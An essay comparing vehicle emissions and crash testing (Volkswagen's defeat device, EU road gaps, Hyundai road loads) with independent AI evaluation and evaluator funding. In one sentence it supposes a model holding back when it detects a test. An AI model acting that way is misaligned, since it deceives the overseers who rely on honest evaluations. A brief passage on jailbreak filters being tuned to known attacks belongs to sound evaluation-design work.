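For the road tests, the researchers used a portable emissions measurement system, a smaller version of laboratory equipment that fits in a car. It continuously measures the concentration of each gas in the exhaust and the exhaust's flow rate. Multiplying the two gives the mass of each gas, and dividing by the distance driven gives grams per kilometre. The team ran the portable system alongside CARB's instruments while the Passat was on the rollers to check that the two agreed.

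*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes five routes. One was mostly motorway driving between Ontario and Los Angeles, and three went through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The fifth climbed about 1,000 metres into the hills towards Mount Baldy. The researchers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle.

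The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.044 grams per kilometre. The cars appear in the published study only as A, B and C, but the researchers later named them.

| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | Road result compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hill route |

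Both Volkswagens were well within the limit in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 0.65 to 1.5 grams per kilometre, or 30 to 70 times its laboratory result. It also far exceeded the limit on the Los Angeles city route, which followed almost the same streets that engineers used decades earlier to develop the official city test.

Ordinary differences between road and laboratory could not explain gaps this large. With the instruments and two people on board, the Volkswagens weighed 9 to 11% more than the weight used in certification. The Jetta's emissions rose by 19 to 90% while it was burning soot out of its particle filter, so even the largest rise did not double them. The road tests began with a warm engine, which should have produced lower emissions than the laboratory test's cold start. The researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes before the tests and found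 none.

The choice of route mattered. The Passat stayed below the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on, so a team that drove only there could have concluded that it was clean. The BMW's result on the hill route shows that one high reading doesn't prove cheating, because steep climbs strain any diesel engine. The Volkswagens stood out because they exceeded the limit on all five routes.

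### How the defeat device worked

The researchers did not know why the Volkswagens polluted so much. "We didn't point and say, 'Volkswagen has a defeat device,'" one of them, Arvind Thiruvengadam, told Autoblog (2015). At the time, the team thought Volkswagen might have an agreement with the EPA.

That was a reasonable guess because US rules let software weaken a car's emission controls in some cases, for example to protect the engine from damage, if the maker discloses this to the EPA and can justify it. A defeat device is hardware or software that makes the controls less effective in normal driving without such a justification.

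The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains how Volkswagen came to use a defeat device. In 2006, its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the US market and realised they couldn't meet the new emissions limits with a car that enough people would want to buy. They wrote software that recognised the published test schedules. When a drive matched one, the car went into "dyno mode" and ran its emission controls properly. Otherwise it stayed in "street mode" and emitted up to 40 times the limit.

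Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and the engineers suspected that dyno mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected a test. They also had the software monitor the angle of the steering wheel, since a driver has little reason to steer when the car is on rollers. Volkswagen sent these changes to existing cars as software updates and told regulators that the updates would improve durability and emissions.

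Researchers later found the code, which had room for ten test profiles, according to UC San Diego. They also found a much simpler method in the Fiat 500X, whose emission controls ran for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. That is about as long as many official tests, so a tester could have exposed it by driving a little longer.

### What California and the EPA added

The West Virginia team presented its results at the end of March 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to cheating until September 2015. In between, CARB and the EPA had to rule out the company's innocent explanations.

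CARB tested the cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. According to an EPA letter quoted by LA Weekly, the company blamed "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions". In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall, which did little to reduce emissions. Alberto Ayala, who led CARB's side of the talks, at first believed he was helping fellow engineers with a technical problem. He told Handelsblatt (2016) that they were still offering him a solution at their last meeting in August 2015.

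Volkswagen admitted using the software only after CARB and the EPA refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale, according to an Associated Press report in Claims Journal. Its engineers confessed to CARB on September 3, 2015, and the EPA issued its first notice of violation on September 18. The university could not have forced that confession, because it had no power to stop Volkswagen from selling cars.

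That notice covered only cars with 2.0-litre engines. To check the larger 3.0-litre models, CARB drove an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg on rollers, using schedules that the software wouldn't recognise. CARB (2015) told Volkswagen on November 2 that both cars showed the same kind of behaviour. The Touareg also failed the standard city test, so simply repeating that test might have caught it. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen then admitted that all its US 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device. Once the regulators knew to change the test, they found the second group of cars within about six weeks of the first notice.

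In all, Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 cars with defeat devices in the US. Its penalties and settlements there came to about $20 billion.

### The truck engines of 1998

The portable equipment grew out of an earlier scandal. In the late 1990s, US regulators found that six makers of heavy truck engines used software that saved fuel on the road but made the engines emit more nitrogen oxides there than in the laboratory. The makers called it a misunderstanding and agreed to a settlement worth $1 billion.

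Claims Journal credits the West Virginia laboratory with discovering the problem, but WVU Magazine credits the regulators instead. A West Virginia University project report says the six makers hired the laboratory under the settlement to propose a mobile system for measuring truck emissions. The university's version is probably right, since it has no obvious reason to play down its own role.

The government had therefore made one industry pay to develop the method that testers later used to catch another. It had also begun to require road testing for trucks, but in 2014, as Thompson and colleagues noted, US rules still did not require it for cars.

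### What regulators changed

A week after the first notice of violation, the EPA warned car makers to expect extra tests. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told them that the agency could test cars under any driving conditions they might reasonably meet in normal use. The EPA calls its new programme "special testing". It includes variations on the standard schedules, new schedules and road tests with portable equipment, and the agency doesn't tell makers in advance which it will use. CARB also announced enhanced testing of diesel cars.

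The new tests soon found other problems, and in January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The West Virginia laboratory tested some of these vehicles too, and *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* reports that the Rams emitted up to about 25 times the limit on the motorway.

The EPA made these discoveries without a larger compliance staff. Its Office of Inspector General found that staffing for cars and light trucks had stayed flat since 2012 while applications rose, and that special testing had added to the pressure on staff. The special testing programme had no written procedures, so the inspector general worried that the agency might drop it when money was short.

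Requiring carmakers to declare their software was less of a safeguard. In 1998 the EPA told carmakers to disclose and justify every device that altered emission controls, but Volkswagen left its software out of its disclosures. The EU introduced a similar duty in 2016. A declaration gives a regulator something to compare with a car's behaviour and makes it easier to punish a carmaker for an undeclared device, but someone still has to look for the device.

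The EU made larger changes through Regulation 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020. Before then, the Commission's scientists could measure excess pollution on the road, but only the national authority that had approved a car could withdraw its approval. The Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Each member state must also check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, so a country with two million new registrations must check at least 50.

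Independent organisations also gained a right to the data they need to test cars, which makers must supply if the organisation has a public interest in safety or the environment and access to suitable facilities. For example, a laboratory can't set its rollers correctly without knowing a car's "road load", the combined resistance from its tyres, drivetrain and the air. If the setting is too low, the engine doesn't work as hard and the car looks cleaner than it is. An EPA audit of makers' road-load figures once led to a $100 million penalty.

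This right to data is the closest vehicle equivalent to giving AI evaluators the developer's harness and settings. Because the tester can reproduce the maker's set-up, the maker can't easily dismiss a bad result as a mistake in the test. Public AI evaluators mostly have to ask developers for the equivalent information as a favour.

### Where AI testing differs

An emissions test measures a physical quantity and compares it with a legal limit. If e(x) is a car's emissions on route x and L is the limit, the tester needs only one ordinary route where:

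e(x) > L

Volkswagen's software was in street mode on almost every normal drive, so most road tests would have found such a route quickly. To show that a model is safely below a danger threshold t, an evaluator needs a much stronger result. The model's score s(m) must satisfy:

s(m) < t for every method m

No tester can try them all.

A small AI tester can still find evidence that an official result was too reassuring, because one genuine success is enough. At the highest price in AISI's March study, $69,387 would buy about 578 attempts at a long hacking task, with 100 million tokens each. If a model succeeds about once in 190 attempts, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If all 578 attempts failed, the tester would learn only that this method rarely or never works. Thompson and colleagues likewise warned against drawing general conclusions about diesels from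 the three vehicles in their car study.

Misleading results also have different causes in the two cases. Volkswagen tuned its cars to pass the test, so regulators needed conditions that the company couldn't predict. Public AI evaluators mostly measure low scores because they lack resources or access. Unannounced tests wouldn't fix this, because a small token budget would limit them just as much. A model may also hold back when it detects a test, which would be much closer to Volkswagen's defeat device.

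The car researchers also had easier access. They rented two cars and borrowed one from a private owner, and they didn't need Volkswagen's permission. Outsiders can test an open-weight model in much the same way, but the developer of a closed model can withhold early access, as Anthropic did from AISI with Mythos 5.1.

AI testers also have no equivalent of the portable instrument that the West Virginia team checked against CARB's laboratory, because the harness changes the score. Volkswagen could dispute the cause of the high readings, but it couldn't plausibly deny that the gases were there. An AI developer can more easily argue that an outside tester's alarming score depends on an unrealistic set-up.

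### Whether budgets have to be equal

The EPA needed to drive the cars differently, and a larger budget for the same tests would not have helped. Some of the evidence was already available at almost no cost. The inspector general reports that roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study, but analysts noticed only afterwards.

Still, the discovery cost more than the price of the study. The portable equipment sells for about $250,000, and CARB provided laboratory tests. The university centre had 17 staff, more than 30 graduate students and contracts worth $3 million to $4 million a year, so the ICCT's award covered only a small extra project for an experienced team. Two government agencies then spent well over a year following up on the results.

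Even so, all of this cost little compared with what a car company spends on developing an engine. The case is therefore good evidence that a public tester can expose a serious error without matching the maker's budget, if it can obtain the product and test it differently. For AI, a limited budget would be better spent on a new harness or a much longer run than on repeating the developer's tests under the same conditions. The evaluator also needs enough staff to follow up a suspicious result, and a regulator that can delay a release while they investigate.

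The West Virginia case is much weaker evidence that a small budget is enough when a government wants to know that a model can't do something dangerous. The team succeeded because the pollution appeared on ordinary roads within a few weeks of driving. A dangerous ability in an AI model may appear only after fine-tuning or hundreds of millions of tokens, so an evaluator needs enough money and access to try what a capable attacker would.

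## Whether improved vehicle tests stay close to real driving

One unusual test was enough to expose Volkswagen's software, but keeping official figures close to real driving takes longer because car makers and drivers change their behaviour after a regulator settles on a test. The EU replaced its laboratory test in 2017, and later measurements of carbon dioxide (CO2) show how well the new test's results have continued to match real driving. A public AI evaluator that pays for better tests likewise needs to know how soon it will have to pay for new ones.

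### The road gap under two European tests

The road gap is the percentage by which a vehicle's emissions in real driving exceed its official laboratory figure:

road gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions × 100%

The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gives both figures for the average petrol car in its first batch of road data. The car's official figure was 145.3 grams of CO2 per kilometre, and on the road it emitted 179.8:

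(179.8 − 145.3) / 145.3 ≈ 23.7%

It used 7.89 litres of petrol per 100 km instead of the official 6.38. Over 15,000 km a year, that is about 227 extra litres.

Some gap between test results and real driving is unavoidable, since no laboratory can reproduce every road and weather condition. Regulators can allow for a steady gap, but a growing one does more harm because it makes cars appear to improve faster than they do.

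Until 2017 the EU used the New European Driving Cycle, a gentle test of just under 20 minutes at an average of about 34 km/h. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, a report for the ICCT (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), puts the road gap under this test at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. Its replacement, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure, lasts 30 minutes and includes faster driving. The new test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all newly registered cars by 2020.

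The new test narrowed the gap without any change to the cars. According to the European Commission, it gives results about 21% higher than the old one. A car with an old official figure of 100 g/km and road emissions of 140 would therefore get a new official figure of 121, and its gap would fall from 40% to about 16%.

Data from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel use, show a similar drop. For cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues calculated a gap of 30% against the old test and about 8% against the new one. By 2023 the gap against the new test had grown to 12%.

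Estimates of this growth have changed considerably. The ICCT first put the 2018 gap under the new test at about 14%, based on only about 500 cars. Using more cars, Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, lowered the 2018 estimate to 7.7% but found that the gap had reached 14.1% by 2022. The 2026 report gives 11 to 12% for 2021 to 2023. It assumes slightly less CO2 per litre of fuel, which alone would lower the 2022 figure by two or three percentage points.

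According to the latest figures, the gap grew by about four points in the five years from 2018, or less than one point a year, compared with more than two points a year under the old test. For ordinary cars, the new test's results seem to be moving away from real driving more slowly, and the drivers' reports suggest that the gap stopped growing in 2024.

### Meters in eight million cars

Since 2021, EU rules have required new cars with an engine to carry an on-board fuel meter, which records the car's fuel use and distance driven. In plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that owners can charge from a socket, it also records electricity use. Garages read the meter when they service the car, and since May 2023 inspectors have read it at roadworthiness tests if the owner agrees. Some cars send their readings to the maker wirelessly, and from November 29, 2026 all newly approved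 models must do so.

Díaz and colleagues started with about 12.5 million records for cars registered between 2021 and 2023. After removing incomplete or implausible readings and repeat readings of the same car, they had data on 7.8 million cars. They weighted the results by how many cars of each model were registered.

| Year of registration | Road gap, combustion cars | Share of these cars with data | Road gap, plug-in hybrids | Share of these hybrids with data |
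|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 41% | 265% | 54% |
| 2022 | 18% | 32% | 323% | 38% |
| 2023 | 19% | 13% | 401% | 16% |

The combustion figures, which include hybrids that owners can't plug in, rose by only 1.5 points before rounding, and some of that rise may come from the smaller sample for 2023. Without the weighting, the 2023 figure would have been about 23%.

A gap of 401% means that plug-in hybrids emitted five times their official figure. The main reason is that official figures assume far more electric driving than owners do. The laboratory measures emissions in battery mode and in engine mode, then combines them using a "utility factor" U, the assumed share of distance driven in battery mode:

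official emissions = U × battery-mode emissions + (1 − U) × engine-mode emissions

The blogger LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the example of a hybrid that emits 160 g/km on petrol and almost nothing on its battery. Its official figure is 40 g/km if U, the share of driving assumed to be on battery, is 75%, and 120 g/km if U is 25%.

Regulators set U using a curve that rises with the car's electric range. A maker that fits a bigger battery therefore gets a lower official figure, whether or not owners charge it. In LeRaffl's example, raising U from 75% to 85% would cut the official figure from 40 to 24 g/km, while a car that was never plugged in would still emit 160 g/km.

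*Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, uses newer data to compare hybrids registered in 2023 and 2024. The average official figure fell from 28 to 24 g/km, while road emissions rose from 138 to 145 g/km, only 14% below those of conventional cars. The 2024 data cover 220,000 hybrids, but early readings tend to come from expensive models that transmit data wirelessly. This may partly explain the rise in road emissions, though it can't plausibly explain a sixfold difference between road and official figures.

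### Why drivers' reports and meters differ

For combustion cars registered in 2023, the meters show a gap of 19% and the drivers' reports only 12%. Díaz and colleagues are not certain why, but think that company cars are a large part of the answer. Company cars make up about 60% of new registrations in Europe, and earlier studies found that their gap was about eight points larger than that of private cars. Spritmonitor.de covers mostly private cars. If it covered only private cars and the meter data included 60% company cars, the expected difference would be:

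0.60 × 8 ≈ 4.8 points

That is most of the actual difference of five to seven points.

Car makers have objected to the drivers' reports. Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* quotes their trade association, ACEA, calling the data behind the ICCT's 2024 study "not fully representative". ACEA considered the meters the only official source, but said they were too new to show trends.

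The carmakers were right about the sample, but the meters have since shown a larger gap between tests and real driving than the drivers' reports did. The carmakers' point about trends also had some merit at the time. The European Commission's first batch of meter data covered only 7.2% of cars registered in 2021, and its petrol and diesel cars were about 7% heavier than average. That batch showed a combined gap of 21%, while the much larger sample in the 2026 report shows 18% for the same year. The European Environment Agency, which publishes the readings, now has data on just over nine million cars, so the objection is much weaker than it was.

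The gap also affects estimates of progress on climate change. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that road emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%. The 1% figure is probably too low, because the estimate relies mainly on drivers' reports up to 2020 and on meters, which show larger gaps, from 2021. Correcting for this change would bring the fall to perhaps 6 or 7%, still less than half the official 16%.

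### How a gap grows

A test has to allow some variation, and makers learn to use it. Under the old European cycle, a maker could begin with a fully charged battery, so that the engine burned no fuel to recharge it. It could test in a laboratory at nearly 30°C, where engines and tyres waste less energy than on a cold road, and declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the one it measured. None of this broke the rules. Four allowances that each cut the official figure by 5% would together produce a gap of about 23%:

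1 / 0.95⁴ ≈ 1.23

Makers also have reason to choose technology that works especially well in the test. Cars stood still for nearly a quarter of the old cycle, so a system that switches the engine off at traffic lights saved more fuel in the laboratory than for most drivers. Cars stand still for only about 13% of the new test.

The utility factor depends on a guess about how often people charge their cars. Even if the guess was made in good faith, it can go out of date, and it matters more as batteries get larger.

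Crash tests have a similar problem. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many carmakers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 the IIHS repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one, a Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for the top rating, and a Toyota RAV4 would have got the lowest.

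The makers had improved the driver's side first, which was sensible and not cheating, since not every car carries a front passenger. But the driver's rating was a poor guide to the front passenger's safety. Some of the SUVs looked the same on both sides but performed differently, so inspecting the structure could not replace a crash test. The IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it rated got the top mark, so makers could evidently fix the problem once someone tested for it.

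### Corrections and the pressure to delay them

The United States has corrected fuel economy figures for buyers since the 1980s. Beginning with 1985 models, the EPA reduced the laboratory result by 10% for city driving and 22% for motorway driving before printing it on a new car's label. By the 2000s these corrections were too small, because people drove faster and used more air conditioning. From 2008 the EPA based its labels on five tests instead of two, and let makers estimate the result for many cars with a formula. For city driving, in miles per gallon, it was:

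label figure = 1 / (0.003259 + 1.1805 / laboratory figure)

A car that achieved 30 miles per gallon in the laboratory would have been labeled 27 under the 1985 rule and about 23.5 under the 2008 rule. The EPA had not updated the first correction for 23 years. It revised the formula again for 2017 models.

The label correction helps buyers but doesn't change what carmakers must achieve, because the fuel economy standards still use unadjusted results. Keeping the unadjusted results allows comparisons over decades, and AISI kept its small token cap on hacking tests for the same reason: comparability. Using unadjusted fuel economy results works only if people remember that they are too favourable.

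The EU plans to adjust the figures that count towards makers' legal targets. The European Union's (2025) regulation on car emissions tells the Commission to publish, by December 31, 2026, a method for correcting each maker's average CO2 figure from 2030 using meter data, and to assess whether this is feasible. The aim is to stop the gap from growing. A simple version would work like this:

corrected average = official average × (1 + gap now) / (1 + gap at the start)

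Suppose a maker exactly meets the current EU target of 93.6 g/km, but the gap between its test results and real driving has grown from 18% to 21%. Correcting for that growth, but not for the original 18%, would raise its average to about 96 g/km, which is 2.4 over the target. At the current penalty of €95 per car for each gram over, a maker that sold a million cars would owe about €226 million.

The correction has to be specific to each maker because gaps vary widely. For combustion cars registered from 2021 to 2023, Díaz and colleagues found an average gap of 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. They argue that the meter data would allow corrections to begin in 2027. The ICCT's version would lower a maker's future targets to make up for its excess emissions.

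The regulation separately requires national authorities to check that the official figures for cars already on the road are correct, and to look for features that artificially improve test results. These checks can reveal a false laboratory figure, but they won't close the gap between an accurate laboratory figure and ordinary driving.

In 2023, the EU agreed to lower the utility factor for plug-in hybrids in two steps, the first of which took effect in 2025. The second was due to begin on November 29, 2026, but the day before, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 version until the end of 2029 for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. From 2030, it would regularly update the factor using data from real driving. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) reports that the freeze would apply retroactively and that member states and the European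 Parliament can still object. According to LeRaffl, a committee of member states votes on the proposal on December 8.

Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the delay gives makers "temporary short-term flexibility" to invest in better hybrids and encourages longer electric ranges. Car makers and parts suppliers had asked the Commission's president for a freeze in March. Their letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (Källenius and Zink, 2026), argued that tightening the utility factor would threaten jobs and leave most hybrids without the incentives that low-emission cars receive. It added that the share of electric driving depends on chargers and prices, and is about 15% in Romania and almost 50% in Scandinavia.

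Better charging would help, but an official figure should describe how people drive now. Even if owners everywhere drove on electricity half the time, LeRaffl's example car would emit 80 g/km, twice the official figure it gets with a factor of 75%. If governments want to protect jobs at hybrid factories, they can openly loosen the targets and keep the measurements accurate.

The 80 km condition is also unlikely to reduce emissions much. The industry reports that the average electric range was already 78.4 km in 2024, about 10 km more than the year before, so many new models will qualify without further improvement. Electric Cars Report (2025) reports T&E's finding that hybrids with a range above 75 km emit more on average than those with 45 to 75 km, because bigger batteries make the cars heavier. Long-range hybrids may also be larger cars in other respects, so this doesn't prove that a bigger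 battery raises a particular car's emissions. But it gives little reason to expect that longer range alone will bring road emissions down to the official figures.

### What AI testing has in place of a meter

Assumptions in AI tests become outdated in much the same way. A token cap is a guess about how long someone will let a model work, just as a utility factor is a guess about how often someone will charge a car. AISI's small cap became a worse guess as models got better at using longer runs, and its hacking tasks soon became too easy. The European driving test lasted decades, while a set of AI tasks may need replacing within a year or two.

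Tests of a model's safeguards are the closest parallel to the IIHS study. A developer that knows which jailbreaks an evaluator usually tries can train its filters to block them, and the model may still fail against a slightly different attack. Evaluators can check for this cheaply by keeping some attacks secret, or by rewording familiar ones, and comparing the results with those from the usual attacks.

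AI testing does not yet have an equivalent of a meter in every car. The closest thing is the usage record a developer keeps for a model it hosts. The developer could report what share of long tasks used more tokens than the official test allowed, without revealing anyone's prompts. If a quarter did, the evaluator would know that its token limit no longer reflected ordinary use. This would be a useful and inexpensive addition, though it would not cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

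Usage records also measure the wrong thing for many safety questions. A fuel meter measures the quantity regulators want, in the same units for every car. Token counts show how much work a model did, but often not whether it succeeded or how much harm it could have done. The average across many cars matters for the climate, but a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know what the most capable attackers can achieve.

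Evaluators therefore still have to remeasure their safety margins themselves, and they should publish the results even when the official test's settings stay the same. The EU's freeze would keep many hybrids' official figures too low until 2030, but anyone can compare those figures with the published meter readings.

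## Whether evaluators who depend on others can stay independent

An outside check on official figures is only useful if the checker can publish an unwelcome result. Public AI evaluators depend on developers, who may give them computing credits and often supply tools and data, and on their governments, which appoint their directors and can block their reports.

### Who pays vehicle testers

Car makers pay for much of the testing of their own cars, but the money reaches testers in different ways. In the US, a maker that applies for an emissions certificate pays the EPA a fee, which the agency sets by regulation to recover its costs. The fee goes into a Treasury fund, and Congress decides how much the EPA can spend. A maker that finds the EPA too strict can't go elsewhere, because no other body issues the certificate.

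In the EU, a carmaker hires a company, called a technical service, to run or watch its tests, and pays it directly. A technical service that finds too many faults could lose the client to a competitor. In 2016 the European Commission proposed ending these direct payments because they could compromise the independence of testing.

Crash-test bodies get more of their money from sources other than carmakers. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and they benefit from accurate ratings because they pay for repairs and injuries after a crash. Euro NCAP rates the safety of cars sold in Europe. Its members are governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, and they sponsor many of its tests, but carmakers can also sponsor tests of their own cars.

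| Tester | Main source of money | Usual source of test cars |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Taxpayers and compulsory fees from makers | Makers before approval, private owners afterwards |
| European technical services | The maker that hires them | The maker |
| IIHS | Car insurers | Dealers |
| Euro NCAP | Members, and makers for some tests | Dealers, or the maker's stock if the car is not yet on sale |

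Buying a car from a dealer keeps the maker from preparing a special one for the test. When Euro NCAP needs a car that isn't on sale yet, it picks the individual car itself, which gives some of the same protection.

The best evidence on paying testers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid.

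A compulsory fee paid to a public body would probably suit AI best. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split the cost of IFP's $84 million plan for CAISSI equally, each would pay $14 million a year, less than 0.3% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. A flat annual fee would be safer than a fee for each test, because the evaluator's income wouldn't depend on how many models a company agreed to submit.

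The EPA can collect its fees because carmakers need its certificate to sell cars. CAISI has no such power, so Congress would have to create a similar fee for AI developers by law. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights might never pay it, and taxpayers would still have to fund tests of those models.

Some members of Congress have considered a system closer to the European one. Transformer describes a draft bill that would have CAISSI license private organisations to audit AI models and require leading developers to have a licensed auditor. If each developer chose and paid its own auditor, the auditors would have the same reason to be lenient as Europe's technical services and the auditors companies are hiring under the White House accord. CAISSI could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

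Insurers that cover cyberattacks might pay for hacking tests, since they lose money when an attack succeeds. Insurers have much less reason to pay for biological tests, because the losses from an engineered pandemic would be far too large for them to cover. Several governments could also fund a shared tester, as Euro NCAP's members do. A shared tester would be harder for one government to silence, but governments might be reluctant to give it classified information.

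### Free computing credits

Developers can also support an evaluator by letting it use their models for free. METR, for example, doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits. Credits are less worrying than a salary or a consulting fee because the evaluator's staff can't keep them as personal income. But a developer can withdraw them after a critical report or set a limit too low for long tests.

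A public evaluator can easily afford short tests, but very long ones could use up the whole computing budget in IFP's larger plan. An evaluator that relied on a company's credits for the long tests could be unable to run most of them if the company withdrew those credits.

An evaluator could reasonably pay for the short tests itself and accept credits from the developer for some long ones, on written terms. The developer should commit all the credits before testing starts and set no conditions on what the evaluator publishes. The evaluator should disclose the value of the credits in its report.

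The evaluator should also buy a little access the way the IIHS buys cars, through an ordinary account that the developer can't trace to the evaluator. It could ask harmless questions through this account and compare the answers with those from the official test version, which would help show whether the developer had supplied an unusually weak model. This wouldn't work for hacking tests, because ordinary accounts have safeguards on.

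### How Hyundai and Kia got their road loads wrong

A tester can run a test correctly and still get the wrong answer if the car maker supplies wrong data, as the EPA found with Hyundai and Kia.

The wrong data were road loads, the resistance settings for the laboratory's rollers. Engineers describe the road load at speed v with three numbers:

F(v) = A + Bv + Cv²

A comes mostly from the tyres, B from parts of the drivetrain whose friction rises with speed, and C mostly from the air. To find them, a driver takes the car up to about 80 miles per hour on a flat track, puts it in neutral and lets it slow down. Instruments record its speed, and the car's mass multiplied by its deceleration gives the force. Engineers then fit the formula to the results and program the rollers with it.

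Small errors in this test matter. Suppose a 1,500 kg car takes 9.3 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 km/h. The average force is:

1,500 kg × 2.78 m/s / 9.3 s ≈ 450 newtons

If a tailwind increases the time to 10.3 seconds, the calculated force falls to about 405 newtons. The rollers will then apply 10% too little resistance at that speed, and the car will appear to use less fuel than it does. Testers drive the track in both directions to cancel the effect of wind.

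After owners complained about high fuel use, the EPA audited the Hyundai Elantra and then other Hyundai and Kia models. It did its own coasting tests and found more resistance than the makers had reported. In November 2012 Hyundai and Kia restated the fuel economy of about 900,000 cars sold in the US. Most labels fell by one or two miles per gallon, but the highway figure for one version of the Kia Soul fell by six. The makers blamed procedural errors and compensated owners for the extra fuel.

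The US government later alleged that the makers had picked favourable results instead of averaging a large number of tests, and had used runs helped by a tailwind. The makers paid the $100 million penalty in 2014 without admitting wrongdoing.

If the EPA had set its rollers with the makers' own figures, its usual spot checks would have repeated this error instead of finding it. The agency had to go back to the track and measure the resistance itself. Depending on a maker for data is fairly safe when the tester can check the data this way and sometimes does.

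### Borrowing a developer's harness

An evaluator that uses a developer's harness unchanged accepts the developer's many choices about tools, memory and instructions, along with their weaknesses. For example, an instruction in the system prompt to avoid risky commands might be sensible in a product but would lower the model's score on a hacking test.

Developers' motives are more mixed than Hyundai's. They want high scores on benchmarks that customers read, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can lead to delays and restrictions. OpenAI complained when ARC Prize's harness made its model look weak at puzzles. A developer has less reason to complain when an evaluator underestimates its model's ability to attack a network, although OpenAI has also published very high hacking scores.

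Borrowed tools do no harm if the evaluator also uses its own and reports the best result. They become dangerous when a small team uses only the developer's harness to save time.

A sample can catch the worst problems. An evaluator could choose 20 of AISI's 71 hacking tasks at random and run each five times with the developer's harness and five times with a simple agent. At $10 a run, that would cost $2,000. It would then count only the tasks on which one harness did better. If the two were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any such task. If there were ten and the simple agent won at least nine, the probability of a result that lopsided by luck would be:

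(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

That would be a strong reason to distrust the developer's harness for hacking, especially if it did well on ordinary software tasks.

A helpful-only model also needs checking, because a developer might supply an early version or damage the model while removing its refusals. The evaluator can give the helpful-only and public versions the same harmless questions. If both score near 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a gap of more than about six points is unlikely to be chance. Equal scores would suggest that the model's general ability is intact, but it could still have lost ability only in dangerous subjects.

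Evaluators depend on companies for test questions too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built under a research agreement with CAISSI. The questions are "dual-use": the answers could help with either legitimate or harmful work. Scale tested about 30 models and found they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

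CAISSI chose the subject, and Scale says it held the questions back so that models couldn't learn them in advance. But Scale also supplies training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. Nothing suggests that Scale has favoured Meta's models or leaked questions. CAISSI could still reduce the risk by having chemists with no ties to developers write extra questions, then checking whether any company's models do unusually badly on them.

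### CAISSI's leadership in 2026

Congress funds CAISI, so it doesn't rely on developers for salaries. But it depends heavily on the administration, which has changed CAISI's leadership and limited what it publishes.

In April 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, but he held the post for only four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and in May called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

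Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites reports that the White House ousted both men. The evidence of political interference is much stronger in Burns's case. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the centre still didn't have one in November.

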